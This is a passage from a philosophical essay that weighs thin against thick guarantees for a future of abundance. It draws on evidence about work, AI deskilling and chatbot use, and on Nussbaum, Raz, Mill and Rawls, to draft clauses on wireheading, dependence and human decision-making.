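*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam and colleagues, 2022) separated work from pay more cleanly, in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in a camp in Bangladesh. Some received paid work, some received equivalent payments without work, and the rest formed a control group. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than money alone did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This is good evidence that money can't replace everything a job provides, though it is weaker evidence about a rich society, because people in a refugee camp have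 few other ways to fill their time.

Retirement helps separate the effect of status from the effect of not working. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used a long-running German survey to follow people as they retired. People who had been unemployed became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no job. People who retired from a job reported little change. The most likely explanation is that retired people no longer feel they are failing to do what others expect of them. If nobody had a job, much of this shame might disappear.

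Retirement may still weaken some abilities. *Mental Retirement* (Rohwedder and Willis, 2010) compared the United States, England and eleven other European countries, and concluded that early retirement harms the memory of people in their early sixties. Other researchers using different methods have since found no such harm. In one of their studies, of older American men, former manual workers may even have benefited.

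Free time also seems to be worth more when other people have it too. Young and Lim (2014), in *Time as a Network Good*, found that unemployed Americans' mood improves at weekends almost as much as workers' does, even though they are free all week. Unemployment is miserable on weekdays partly because everyone else is busy. A society without jobs would remove that problem, and could replace the contact and status that people now get from work. It is less clear where people would find the daily structure and shared purpose that the committees, leagues and tournaments of the third test future are meant to imitate.

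### Letting a machine do the thinking

Nobody has directly tested Vallor's worry about moral deskilling, but Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied a simpler skill. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers asked whether doctors who get used to this help become worse at finding adenomas without it.

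Researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before it became routine and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after. The plausible range for this fall of 6 percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5. In comments published by The Hospitalist, the researchers said they had expected a smaller effect on such experienced doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

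The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) points out that the doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the two periods, or detection rates may have changed for another reason. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave reporters a similar warning, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A newer and larger trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the AI system GI Genius. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

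| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Both studies' results are compatible with a moderate loss of skill. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent after adjustment, with a plausible range from 11 to 47 per cent. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7 per cent, with a plausible range from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. However, the studies measured different things, and the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients.

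The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. But after adjusting for which doctor did each procedure, they were not clearly better without it afterwards than they had been at the start. Trainees might have been expected to improve over those two years or so, which suggests that the AI did not teach them much, though some of them did very few procedures in the last phase. The result gives little support to an Aristotelian who hopes that a machine can train judgement by example.

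Language models can do more of a person's thinking than a system that marks spots on a screen. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students without one, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without chatbots. Another group used a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of answers. They scored even higher in practice, and did about as well in the exam as students who had never had a chatbot.

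Adults who are paid to learn can make the same mistake. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. The half who could use an assistant based on GPT-4o finished only slightly faster than the others, and averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without it. Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to learn more than those who only had it write the code.

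Both experiments used models that are now well out of date and measured learning over a short period. Newer models could be better at teaching, but they also give people less reason to learn. The results support a narrow version of the Aristotelian objection: people who can get an answer without effort often take it and learn less as a result. The results also suggest that a small design change can prevent much of the harm, and none of the twelve principles requires or forbids such a change.

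### Company from a chatbot

Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. These assignments made little difference overall. But people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and saw less of other people. Heavy use may isolate people, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

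In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly an AI tried to form a relationship with its users. In trials with 3,532 people, users found a moderately friendly AI the most appealing and became most attached to it. After a month, heavy users showed signs of wanting more but no clear improvement in psychological or social health. This resembles the gap between wanting and liking that Berridge found in rats, although the evidence is of a very different kind.

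People in a secure society with good chatbots might therefore spend many hours with them for little benefit. But although people can form a habit in a month, friendships probably take longer to lose, so neither experiment shows whether chatbots would gradually replace human company. If they did, people would be giving up the opportunities for human contact that Principle 9 protects but doesn't require anyone to use.

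### From a three-year payment to a permanent floor

A temporary payment gives people a strong reason to keep their jobs, since they will need them when it ends. In the American trial, recipients looked harder for work in the final year, as the payments neared their end. The sums were also much too small to make work unnecessary. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. By a rough calculation (not by Vivalt and colleagues), a household with the average starting income of $29,900 would have stopped earning altogether only if it had received about $103,000 a year, instead of $12,000. Nobody knows whether people would keep responding at the same rate to payments that large.

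The recipients also lived among people who still worked. The trials could therefore be too hopeful, because recipients could still rely on teachers, colleagues and customs that a working society had produced. A generation that grew up not expecting to work might never acquire the habits that helped the German recipients. But the trials could equally understate how valuable free time would be if everyone had it, as Young and Lim's findings about weekends suggest.

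A few payments come closer to being permanent and universal. Alaska has long paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but it was only $1,606 in 2019, according to Vivalt and colleagues. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina shares casino profits among its members, whether or not they work. In *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes*, Akee and colleagues (2010) found that an extra $4,000 a year gave children in the poorest households about one more year of education by age 21. This is encouraging evidence about a second generation, but these families were escaping poverty and still needed to earn a living.

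Another problem is that most of the studies ask people how satisfied they are, and wireheads would probably report being very satisfied. The German question about purpose comes closer to what Aristotelians care about, but the man who devotes sixty years to his stamp-sorting league might also report a strong sense of purpose. Only the studies of memory in retirement and of skill with AI tested how well people could do something, and none of the AI studies lasted more than a few years.

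The most informative evidence would come from people who had been secure since childhood and expected to remain so. If they still mastered difficult skills, kept close friends and ran their own clubs and councils without being pushed, a thin guarantee would look sufficient even by an Aristotelian standard. If they were as satisfied as their grandparents but did these things much less, the result would support the perfectionist objection, though many hedonists would see nothing wrong. If satisfaction fell too, the result would be easier to act on, because both sides would want to know what had gone wrong.

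Evidence of decline would not show that a thicker guarantee could prevent it. Researchers could test this by giving some towns money alone, and others the same money together with teachers, workshops and real responsibility for local decisions. They would need to test people's skills and record who took part, as well as ask the usual questions about happiness. If the second group of towns did no better after twenty years, perfectionists would have little reason to make those additions permanent. If it did much better, defenders of a thin guarantee would have to explain why people should go without the additions.

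## What a thicker guarantee would say and what it could secure

Perfectionists accept that knowledge, friendship and virtue require self-direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this limit led Immanuel Kant to deny that we can have a duty to perfect other people. A thicker guarantee could therefore secure only the conditions for these goods.

A guarantee of mathematics, for example, could take four forms:

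- an outcome: every adult understands some advanced mathematics
- an opportunity: anyone who wants to learn has books, a teacher and time
- a developed capacity: every child learns to follow a proof and construct one
- the survival of a practice: some people can always check a new proof without a machine

A government could not deliver the outcome, because some adults would refuse to study. It could easily provide the opportunity, but people might ignore it for centuries. Developing the capacity means making children study. The survival of the practice is harder to express as anyone's right, since mathematics could die out even if nobody ever turned a student away. Most of the twelve principles provide opportunities or protect people from interference, so a thicker guarantee would mainly add developed capacities and surviving practices.

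### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) defines a capability as a real opportunity to do or be something, and a functioning as actually doing or being it. In an example she borrows from the economist Amartya Sen, a fasting person and a starving person are equally short of food, but only the fasting person could choose to eat.

A capability in this sense combines a person's trained abilities, which Nussbaum calls internal capabilities, with social conditions in which she can use them. A woman who has learned to argue about politics has the internal capability, but she lacks the full, or "combined," capability if the government jails its critics.

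Nussbaum thinks a decent society must secure ten capabilities for every citizen.

| Capability | What people must be able to do | Nearest of the twelve principles |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Live a human life of normal length | 6, 7 |
| Bodily health | Have good health, food and shelter | 6, 7 |
| Bodily integrity | Move freely, be safe from violence, and make sexual and reproductive choices | 1, 6, 10; none mentions reproduction |
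| Senses, imagination and thought | Think and create in a way that education has developed; speak and worship freely | 8, 10; access to education only |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and feel gratitude or justified anger | 9, in part |
| Practical reason | Form a view of the good and reflect critically on their plans | 2, 3, 11, in part |
| Affiliation | Live with and care about others, as equals in dignity | 9; no rule against discrimination |
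| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and nature | None |
| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation | None |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, own property and seek work on equal terms | 5, 11, in part |

In Nussbaum's view, practical reason and affiliation should shape how people receive everything else on the list. Feeding people well without giving them a say in planning their own nutrition treats them like infants. The machines feed the wireheads in much this way.

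Everyone must reach an ample threshold in all ten areas, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortage in another. For political rights, the threshold is equality. A law that gave women half as many votes as men would insult them, even if half a vote gave them considerable influence. Housing, by contrast, may only need to be decent, even if some people have better houses.

Nussbaum lets each nation set the exact levels and wants them to be demanding but achievable, which is a good reason not to fix them permanently. Nobody setting a minimum for health care in 1900 could have included antibiotics, and "a human life of normal length" would be a poor minimum if medicine let most people live for three centuries. Kao, in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, quotes the philosopher Susan Wolf's objection that it seems absurd to worry about starving people's relationship to nature. Abundance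 would largely answer that objection.

Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and leave adults to decide whether to use them. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum 2003) gives the example of the American Amish, who think it wrong to take part in politics but support other citizens' right to vote. They can accept a right to vote, but compulsory voting would violate their beliefs. Nussbaum also insists that a right on paper is not enough, because a woman who faces violence for leaving the house isn't really able to vote.

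Children are the main exception. The state may require functioning from them, for example by making them go to school, because they cannot otherwise become capable adults. Kao lists education, health, emotional well-being, bodily integrity and dignity as areas where Nussbaum allows this.

Perfectionists can take some encouragement from Nussbaum's concession that capabilities would be pointless if people never used them and "slept all through life". The wireheads come close to doing that. At first they have all ten capabilities and don't use them, but their abilities may fade. After a century, a wirehead might be unable to follow an argument or comfort a friend, and an open library would not restore those abilities.

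It is less clear whether Nussbaum would stop him. Kao reports that Nussbaum's earlier book, *Women and Human Development*, lets the state restrict acts by which adults give up a capability entirely or endanger it irreversibly, including the use of dangerous drugs. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum still rules out slavery by voluntary contract, but she treats hard drugs as a matter of reasonable disagreement and leaves most such cases to ordinary politics. Copying her list into the floor would therefore not settle whether to permit wireheading.

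### Autonomy and the right to a human decision

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) suggests a shorter thick guarantee. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises Raz's requirements for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation.

Raz illustrates an adequate range of options by describing two people who lack one. A man has fallen into a pit where he has enough food, but he can choose only such things as when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, so all her choices are about survival. Neither can choose what sort of life to lead. A thin guarantee would rescue the woman. The people with busy but pointless lives are more like the man in the pit, although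 they have company and can choose whom to marry.

Raz thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that some people may still need access to immoral options to have an adequate range of options. He also sees no plausible case for providing everyone with an adequate range, which is a problem for anyone who wants to include one in a guaranteed minimum.

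The condition about mental abilities adds most to the twelve principles. Ferracioli and Terlazzo (2014), in *Educating for Autonomy*, argue that Nussbaum's political account of autonomy includes freedom from coercion and a set of options, but leaves out the mental capacity to use them. For example, a girl whose family has taught her always to obey may not believe she is entitled to accept a place at university. Ferracioli and Terlazzo want public schools to teach children that they may make such choices, even against the customs they grew up with. They defend this because autonomy helps people find meaning in their lives, and don't claim that an autonomous life is better in itself. Someone who is unsure which lives are best can therefore accept their argument.

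Ober and Tasioulas propose a human right to a human decision. It would cover decisions that significantly affect a person's rights, duties or basic interests, such as who gets a job, a prison sentence or priority for medical treatment. The right would forbid letting an AI system make some of these decisions, and for others it would let people opt out beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards.

The case against this right is that AI judges would be faster and more consistent than human ones, and might become more accurate. Speed matters in India, for example, which has a backlog of about 30 million cases. Ober and Tasioulas reply that people also care how a judge reaches a decision. They want to know the judge's real reasons and to have someone accountable. Future systems might satisfy both demands, but Ober and Tasioulas think the loss of solidarity would remain. Unlike a machine, a human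 judge who shows mercy to an offender with a terrible childhood can recognise that she might have ended up in his place.

The choice between banning machine judges and letting people opt out of them matters more if machines judge better than humans. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's courts decide a million cases a year, and human judges get 4 per cent wrong while machines get 1 per cent wrong. A ban would cause 30,000 extra mistakes a year, and many of the victims would have preferred a machine. If instead 1 per cent of people opted out, there would be about 300 extra mistakes, all in cases where someone had asked for a human. But if each judge heard 200 cases a year, those 10,000 cases would employ only 50 judges, so an opt-out, though fairer to the people in court, would do little to preserve human judgement as a common skill.

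Ober and Tasioulas don't claim to have proved that the right exists or to have settled which decisions it covers. They accept that cultures may differ and expect democratic publics to work out the details.

### Rewriting principle 12

Cotton-Barratt's principle 12 lets every person and community choose freely how far to integrate with technology. An amendment to deal with irreversible wireheading could add a waiting period, a ban or a reversibility requirement.

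A two-year waiting period would protect people who ask for an implant during a bad month. It would stop few people in the first test future, where people are already well informed and take time to think. A trial might inform them better, but if the implant caused craving, people who had tried it might no longer be able to judge it fairly.

A ban would exclude the wireheading future if the state could enforce it. The ban would be hard to word, because outlawing devices that produce pleasure by acting on the brain could also outlaw treatments for depression and comfort for the dying. The police might have to look for home-made implants by scanning people's brains, which could violate principle 4. A permanent ban would also be a terrible mistake if hedonists are right about what makes a life good.

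Reversibility requires more than an off switch, because a wirehead may never want to use it. The implant could switch itself off for three months every five years and restart only if the wirehead asked. He would have agreed to these breaks in advance, but he might object when one began, so principles 1 and 2 would need an exception. Someone who had the implant removed after eighty years would also need a home, company and help relearning what he had forgotten, because otherwise he would have little to return to.

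The effect of the breaks would depend on what people choose during them. If 5 per cent of wireheads gave up their implants for good at each break, about 60 per cent would still have them after fifty years. If half gave them up each time, about one in a thousand would.

John Stuart Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery, in *On Liberty*, offers some support for a requirement of reversibility. It runs roughly as follows:

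1. We normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty.
2. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act.
3. His choice therefore defeats the purpose of leaving people free to choose.
4. So regard for liberty gives nobody a reason to uphold the sale.

Step 2 describes a wirehead who edits his preferences so that he can never want to stop. It does not cover one who can still think clearly and switch his implant off, because he has kept his liberty even if he never uses it. Mill's argument concerns the loss of future liberty, which slavery and editing one's preferences this way both cause. A critic might reply that slavery is wrong because one person controls another, while nobody controls the wirehead, but Mill's argument does not depend on that control.

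Even so, Mill's conclusion would not help this wirehead. If courts refuse to enforce a slavery contract, a slave who changes his mind can leave. The wirehead will never change his mind, so somebody would have to stop him beforehand or alter him afterwards. Either would be a greater interference than the one Mill defended.

His argument might also rule out voluntary death, which ends all future use of liberty too, yet many people think a dying patient may choose it. But the patient has little liberty left to lose, while the wirehead may be giving up centuries of it. The amendment could therefore make an exception for severe suffering that nothing else relieves.

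Mill argues in *Principles of Political Economy* that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but not when they make an irreversible decision about something they haven't experienced. This exception supports regular breaks even for a wirehead who hasn't edited his preferences.

Santa Clara University's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* applies the comparison with slavery to a future in which AI creates people's desires and is their only means of satisfying them. The comparison is weaker there. People could drift into that dependence through thousands of small choices, most of them easy to reverse at the time, so there may be no single act for a law to forbid.

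An amended principle 12 might read:

> Every person and community may choose how far to integrate with technology. Nobody may make an adult permanently unable to reconsider that choice, even with the adult's consent, unless nothing else can relieve severe suffering. Anyone whose device prevents them from judging whether to keep it must have regular breaks from it, long enough to decide freely, and help returning to ordinary life if they want it. No community may require its members to use such a device.

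The rule about breaks should not cover every device that affects mood, because it would then make some people with severe depression ill again every five years, so the draft applies it only to people who cannot judge the device while using it. The amendment would coerce wireheads at the start of each break, and it would also coerce people who want to fix their preferences permanently. It would still allow a world in which nearly everyone had an implant and chose it again every five years.

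The ban on making people unable to reconsider is the best candidate to make permanent. The length of the breaks and the definition of a device should stay changeable, since nobody yet knows what these implants would do.

### Four clauses in the three test futures

The amendment does nothing about stagnation or pointless work. Four broader clauses might, although each of them leaves gaps.

| Clause | Wireheading | Comfortable stagnation | Busy but pointless lives |
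|---|---|---|---|
| Education to competence | Excludes it only for children | Allows it | Allows it |
| Real options for demanding activity | Allows it, but helps people who refuse the implant | Allows it | Excludes it only if every available activity is trivial |
| Protection against engineered dependence | Excludes implants that work by craving | Allows it | Allows it |
| Preserved human roles | Excludes it if nobody is left to fill the roles | Allows it | Excludes it in the areas the clause covers |

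Education to competence would require every child to learn how to weigh evidence, question an argument, look after another person and reach decisions with others, and to show that they could do so without a machine. This would prevent a generation from growing up without practising its own judgement. But competent adults could still choose the implant at thirty, or let their skills fade by relying on an earpiece to make their decisions. The people in the stagnant civilisation already have good schools, and even a school that made every pupil attempt an unsolved problem couldn't ensure that any of them solved it.

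The state would have to coerce children, as well as any parents who wanted to keep them away from such lessons. Schools would also need AI tutors that make pupils think, like the version that gave hints to the Turkish students. Nussbaum gives a reason to put this clause first. She says education is often "fertile", Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit's term for a functioning or capability that helps people gain others. The guarantee could make the duty to educate permanent but should let the curriculum change. Kao reports that Nussbaum regards even literacy as a modern form of a more general capability, which people in other times may have had without reading.

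A guarantee of real options would give everyone teachers, equipment and time for several demanding activities, including some that could occupy most of a life. In the wireheading future, the state could help the few people who refused implants find one another and live together, but it could not force anyone else to join them. In the stagnant future, it could keep laboratories open, but they might stand empty. The third test future would meet the guarantee if its leagues and tournaments were difficult enough, even though nothing outside them depended on the results.

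This clause would mostly coerce taxpayers, but it could also restrict innovation. Wall argues that supporting autonomy has a conservative side, which conflicts with the market's tendency to destroy old ways of working and with eagerness for new technology. If cheap machines put every watchmaker out of business, for example, a child could no longer choose to learn the trade from one. Davradou and Wood similarly use Raz's idea of adequate options to argue for conserving the environment. No society could preserve every craft and landscape, so a permanent text should guarantee only that demanding options will exist. Each generation could then vote on which ones to pay for.

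Protection against engineered dependence would forbid designing products so that people become unable to stop using them or to manage without them. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two dimensions of autonomy that AI could affect, agency and authenticity. Someone who can no longer plan a day without an AI adviser has lost some agency, while someone whose adviser has made her want more advice may have desires that are not authentically hers. The clause should cover both cases.

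A thicker guarantee would exclude an implant that people kept using because they craved it, which even hedonists should welcome. It would allow one that people kept using because they really enjoyed it. It would miss dependence that nobody intended, as when competing hospitals each adopt AI and their doctors gradually stop learning to diagnose. It should not ban everything people need. A diabetic depends on insulin, but the manufacturer did not create that need.

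This clause would mainly coerce manufacturers, so it would interfere less with private choices than an implant ban. Users would still lose some products they want. The general prohibition could be permanent, but regulators would have to revise their tests for dependence as products changed.

A clause preserving human roles would leave the final decision to people in some matters, such as criminal sentences, public budgets and amendments to the guarantee. Of all the clauses, it would change the third test future most, because a machine could no longer discard the votes of the committee that runs the water supply. An official could still comply with the wording by signing whatever a machine recommended, so the clause might also require officials to write down their own reasons before seeing the machine's advice.

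There might also be too few roles to change most people's lives. If a city of a million adults filled 5,000 such posts by lot each year, 300,000 people could serve once over sixty years. That is three in ten, and the rest would still have only their leagues and tournaments.

If every adult had an implant, the state would have to call some of them out to serve, much as courts now summon jurors. The clause would also impose human mistakes on people who would rather have a machine decide, unless it let them opt out. The list of roles should be easy to revise, because today's drafters could mistake familiar institutions for permanent human needs, as Aristotle did with slavery. Amending the guarantee has the best claim to be a permanent role, since people need it to correct everything else.

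An amendable guarantee can still give people security. Nussbaum, again following Wolff and De-Shalit, thinks people must be able to count on keeping their capabilities. She suggests that a written constitution can help if amending it requires a slow process and more than a simple majority, though it also needs courts that people can use and judges they have reason to trust. Such a constitution would be harder to change than ordinary law, but less rigid than one that an AGI enforced exactly as its founders understood it.

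Even together, the four clauses would not prevent voluntary stagnation. To prevent it, drafters would have to guarantee an outcome, and nobody can compel people to have new ideas. But drafters could require each generation to keep archives, research funds and a few thousand trained scientists, so that people who tired of stagnation could start again without having to rediscover how to do research.

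### Children and minds designed to want little

The drafters would also have to decide what happens before a person is old enough to choose. Nussbaum rules out destroying a child's capabilities, so parents could not choose an implant for a baby. An older teenager who asked for one would be a harder case, but people who expected to live for centuries would lose little by waiting until they were thirty.

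Designers could evade a rule about implants by creating a child who wanted little from the start. Nussbaum's theory gives this child some protection, because she holds in *Women and Human Development* that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. In *Creating Capabilities*, she considers people with severe cognitive disabilities, many of whom might be satisfied without an education. She argues that a society still fails to respect a child with Down syndrome if it doesn't develop the child's mind. By the same reasoning, a child designed to be incurious would be entitled to a good school.

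An artificial mind would not have this protection, because Nussbaum's account of human entitlements covers only beings who have human parents and are capable of some active striving. Gilabert's approach in *Perfectionism and Dignity* is broader. He thinks a good life for a human being consists at least partly in developing the individual's valuable capacities, whether or not they are distinctive of the species. If the same holds for artificial minds, one that could deliberate but did not want to would be missing something good.

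But a mind built without the ability to deliberate would have no such capacity to develop. A rule that protected only existing capacities would give designers a reason to remove the ability itself, which is worse than removing the wish to use it. Gilabert partly answers this by saying that we can have reason to acquire valuable capacities we lack, such as the night vision of cats. By the same reasoning, the makers of a new mind might have reason to give it the ability to deliberate.

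The makers could still argue that they had harmed nobody, because a different design would have produced a different mind. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A clause can avoid it by restricting what designers may do, without claiming that the new mind is a victim. For example, it could forbid anyone to create a mind that does the work of a person but cannot question how others treat it. This would rule out a workforce designed for obedience. It would still allow dog breeding, simple, contented creatures made for company, and the happiness machines, because none of these minds does the work of a person.

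This clause would coerce designers and communities that wanted docile members. The alternative is to let people create such minds but deny them votes unless they pass a test of judgement. That would be much more dangerous, because a government could use the same test against disabled people. Nussbaum wants disabled people to have the same political entitlements as everyone else, with a surrogate to vote for them if necessary.

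There is a strong case for making the ban on designing minds for obedience permanent, because a generation that ignored it might leave successors who could never object. But the definition of a mind that can question its treatment would have to stay open to revision, because a permanent definition could exclude kinds of mind that nobody has yet imagined.

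## Whether a thicker guarantee could win broad endorsement

Suppose a teachers' union and an evangelical church both endorse a clause promising every child an education to competence. Their endorsement could mean three different things. They might only have signed the text. They might also support the clause for their own reasons, the union because it values independent judgement and the church because it believes God gave children their talents. Or they might accept that neither could ever withdraw from it, even if schools later taught things the church thought false. A long list of signatures is weak evidence of support and almost no evidence that the signatories would accept being bound permanently.

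The philosopher John Rawls called support of the middle kind an overlapping consensus, an agreement on political principles among people who support them for different moral or religious reasons. He contrasted it with a truce that each side keeps only because it is too weak to win. Rawls thought Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe had such a truce, since both believed that rulers should uphold the true religion. A truce would be a poor basis for a permanent guarantee, because very powerful AI could quickly change who is strong enough to win.

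Cotton-Barratt hopes that people who would never agree on a full programme could agree on a minimal list. Rawls gives a philosophical reason to expect that they could.

### Rawls and Quong on disagreement

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents, religion or idea of a good life. He argues that they would reject perfectionist principles, roughly as follows:

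1. They don't know what they will turn out to value, and they have no agreed standard for ranking ways of life.
2. If they adopted a perfectionist principle anyway, other people might use it to restrict their liberty, including their freedom of religion.
3. They care too much about that liberty to take the risk.
4. So they would choose equal liberties and fair shares, and leave excellence to voluntary associations.

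Rawls allows that some activities are more excellent than others, but he denies that such rankings should settle what people owe one another. A perfectionist can reduce the risk in step 2 by ranking every thick clause below the basic liberties. The people choosing would then risk mainly money, since any of them might turn out to prefer solitude and still have to pay for other people's choirs.

*Political Liberalism* (1993) adds an explanation of why disagreement about the good life persists. Even honest, intelligent people weigh complicated evidence and interpret vague ideas differently, and they judge from different experiences. Rawls concludes that a free society will always contain several reasonable views of the good, and that only oppression could keep everyone loyal to one of them. He applies this to liberal views too, so a state would have to use force even to unite its citizens around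 Mill's ideal of individuality.

Rawls thinks the most basic laws should rest on ideas that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept. He is less strict about ordinary laws. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he allows citizens to vote to spend public money on protecting a wilderness simply because it is beautiful. A parliament could presumably fund observatories or orchestras in the same way, but his stricter rule applies to a permanent guarantee.

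The same rule causes trouble for thin guarantees, because a list can avoid ranking ways of life and still contain clauses that many people reject on principle. Principle 1 of Cotton-Barratt's list gives people rights over their own bodies, and someone who believes that abortion kills a child can't accept it without an exception. Principle 12 protects radical enhancement, which many religious people would regard as an insult to God's creation.

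Perfectionists often object that people disagree about justice as much as they disagree about the good. If disagreement rules out a guarantee of friendship, they argue, it should also rule out a guarantee of income, since libertarians and socialists will never agree about taxes. Jonathan Quong gives the best-known reply in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). He distinguishes disagreements among people who share basic premises from disagreements among people who don't. Reasonable citizens, as he defines them, already accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people. If they argue about whether a hospital should treat the youngest patients first, each can therefore appeal to fairness in terms the others recognise, whereas a nun and a hedonist arguing about whether prayer is worth devoting a life to may have no common standard.

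Timothy Fowler and Zofia Stemplowska (2015) object that the line between justice and the good is not so clear. Two people can agree that friendship is valuable and disagree only about how much it matters, while two others can disagree about the basic principles of justice. A libertarian who sees society as a collection of owners making contracts, for example, seems to reject Quong's starting point. Quong can exclude such people by calling them unreasonable, but then the agreement holds partly by definition.

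His distinction still helps sort the clauses of a thick guarantee. People who see one another as free and equal citizens have a shared reason to want everyone to be able to weigh evidence and take part in decisions, but no equally obvious shared reason to value discovery or play. So the clause on education to competence could win the support of reasonable citizens more easily than one protecting science for its own sake, although a drafter could defend science by its benefits to health.

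### Nussbaum's claim to a consensus

Nussbaum believes that people of many religions and philosophies could support her ten capabilities as shared political aims, but she does not side with the perfectionists. In an article on political liberalism in global affairs, she accuses Mill and Raz of trying to replace existing religions with a religion of utility or autonomy. She argues that only "thin and narrow" conceptions of value, including her own, respect diversity. Her list is thicker than the twelve principles, but she wants governments to secure it without declaring that a life without play or friendship is a worse life.

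Nussbaum claims only that a consensus could form, and she quotes Rawls admitting that he does not try to prove that one would. She leaves the details to each nation's constitution. Doing the same with a thick guarantee would make it easier to agree to, but people would be agreeing to less.

Susan Moller Okin (2003) doubted that Nussbaum had found even the beginnings of a consensus. She thought parts of Nussbaum's list owed more to the life of an educated, artistic Western woman than to the Indian women Nussbaum had talked to. She compared the list with *Voices of the Poor*, a World Bank project that recorded the views of tens of thousands of poor people. Those people wanted enough to live on, good health, safety and some control over their lives, as well as dignity and good relations with their families and neighbours. Their answers support Okin's complaint about the more artistic items on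 the list. They also suggest that relationships matter to poor people even before everyone has enough food.

Alison Jaggar (2006) objects that when Nussbaum seeks agreement, she discounts preferences formed under ignorance or intimidation, which leaves the philosopher to decide whose disagreement counts. This resembles Terlazzo's worry about adaptive preferences, but it affects the evidence of consensus itself. If drafters can set aside a village's objections because its people have adapted to hardship, they can always report that everyone who understood the list accepted it.

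Amartya Sen, who developed the capability approach before Nussbaum, accepts lists of capabilities made for a particular purpose, such as measuring poverty, but refuses to endorse one final list for every purpose. He argues that a final list would prevent the public from learning through discussion what it has reason to value. So the approach's two most prominent defenders agree on much of its content but disagree about whether to set it down in a permanent list.

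### Perfectionists who want public agreement

Joseph Chan defends a "moderate perfectionism" in *Legitimacy, Unanimity, and Perfectionism* (2000). He agrees with Rawls that a state should not impose a complete doctrine of the good life, but he thinks people can agree on particular judgements without sharing a doctrine. A Buddhist and an atheist might both say that practical wisdom, friendship and knowledge are good, and that a life ruined by addiction is bad, without deciding whether a monk lives better than a surgeon. Chan would let the state act on such judgements one at a time, mainly through subsidies and support for voluntary groups.

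Chan's approach fits the clause against engineered dependence well, since people with very different ideals can recognise that craving without enjoyment is bad. It offers less support for making the clause permanent. Moderate perfectionism is moderate largely because governments can withdraw a piecemeal subsidy when opinion changes or the policy fails. Chan also sees no reason to let majorities settle disagreements about justice but not disagreements about the good. Majority decisions can produce fair laws about arts funding, but the majority that drafted a permanent clause would be deciding for everyone who came later.

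Collis Tahzib goes further in *A Perfectionist Theory of Justice* (2022), which borrows Rawls's method but changes its starting point. Rawls and Quong begin with citizens who want to cooperate fairly, and Tahzib adds that these citizens also want to strive together for human excellence on fair terms. They may disagree about whether to fund theatres or mathematics, but they argue from a shared standard. By Quong's own test, their disagreement resembles disagreement about justice, so the state may support moral, intellectual and artistic excellence.

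Critics can say that Tahzib has excluded the contented hermit and the hedonist from his group of citizens. He can answer that Quong excludes people too. The answer is fair, but it weakens both theories as predictions of broad endorsement. Quong shows what people committed to fair cooperation could accept, and Tahzib does the same for people committed to excellence. Neither can show how many of the world's eight billion people belong to his group. Estimating that requires evidence from surveys and from texts that people have signed.

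### What governments have already signed

Governments have endorsed perfectionist-sounding clauses since 1948. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights directs education towards "the full development of the human personality", and two later treaties contain similar language. The drafters included such an aim because a representative of the World Jewish Congress had objected that an earlier draft of the education article contained nothing about the spirit of education, and that Nazi Germany had also provided schools.

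| Text | Wording | States that accepted it | States that also allow individual complaints | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
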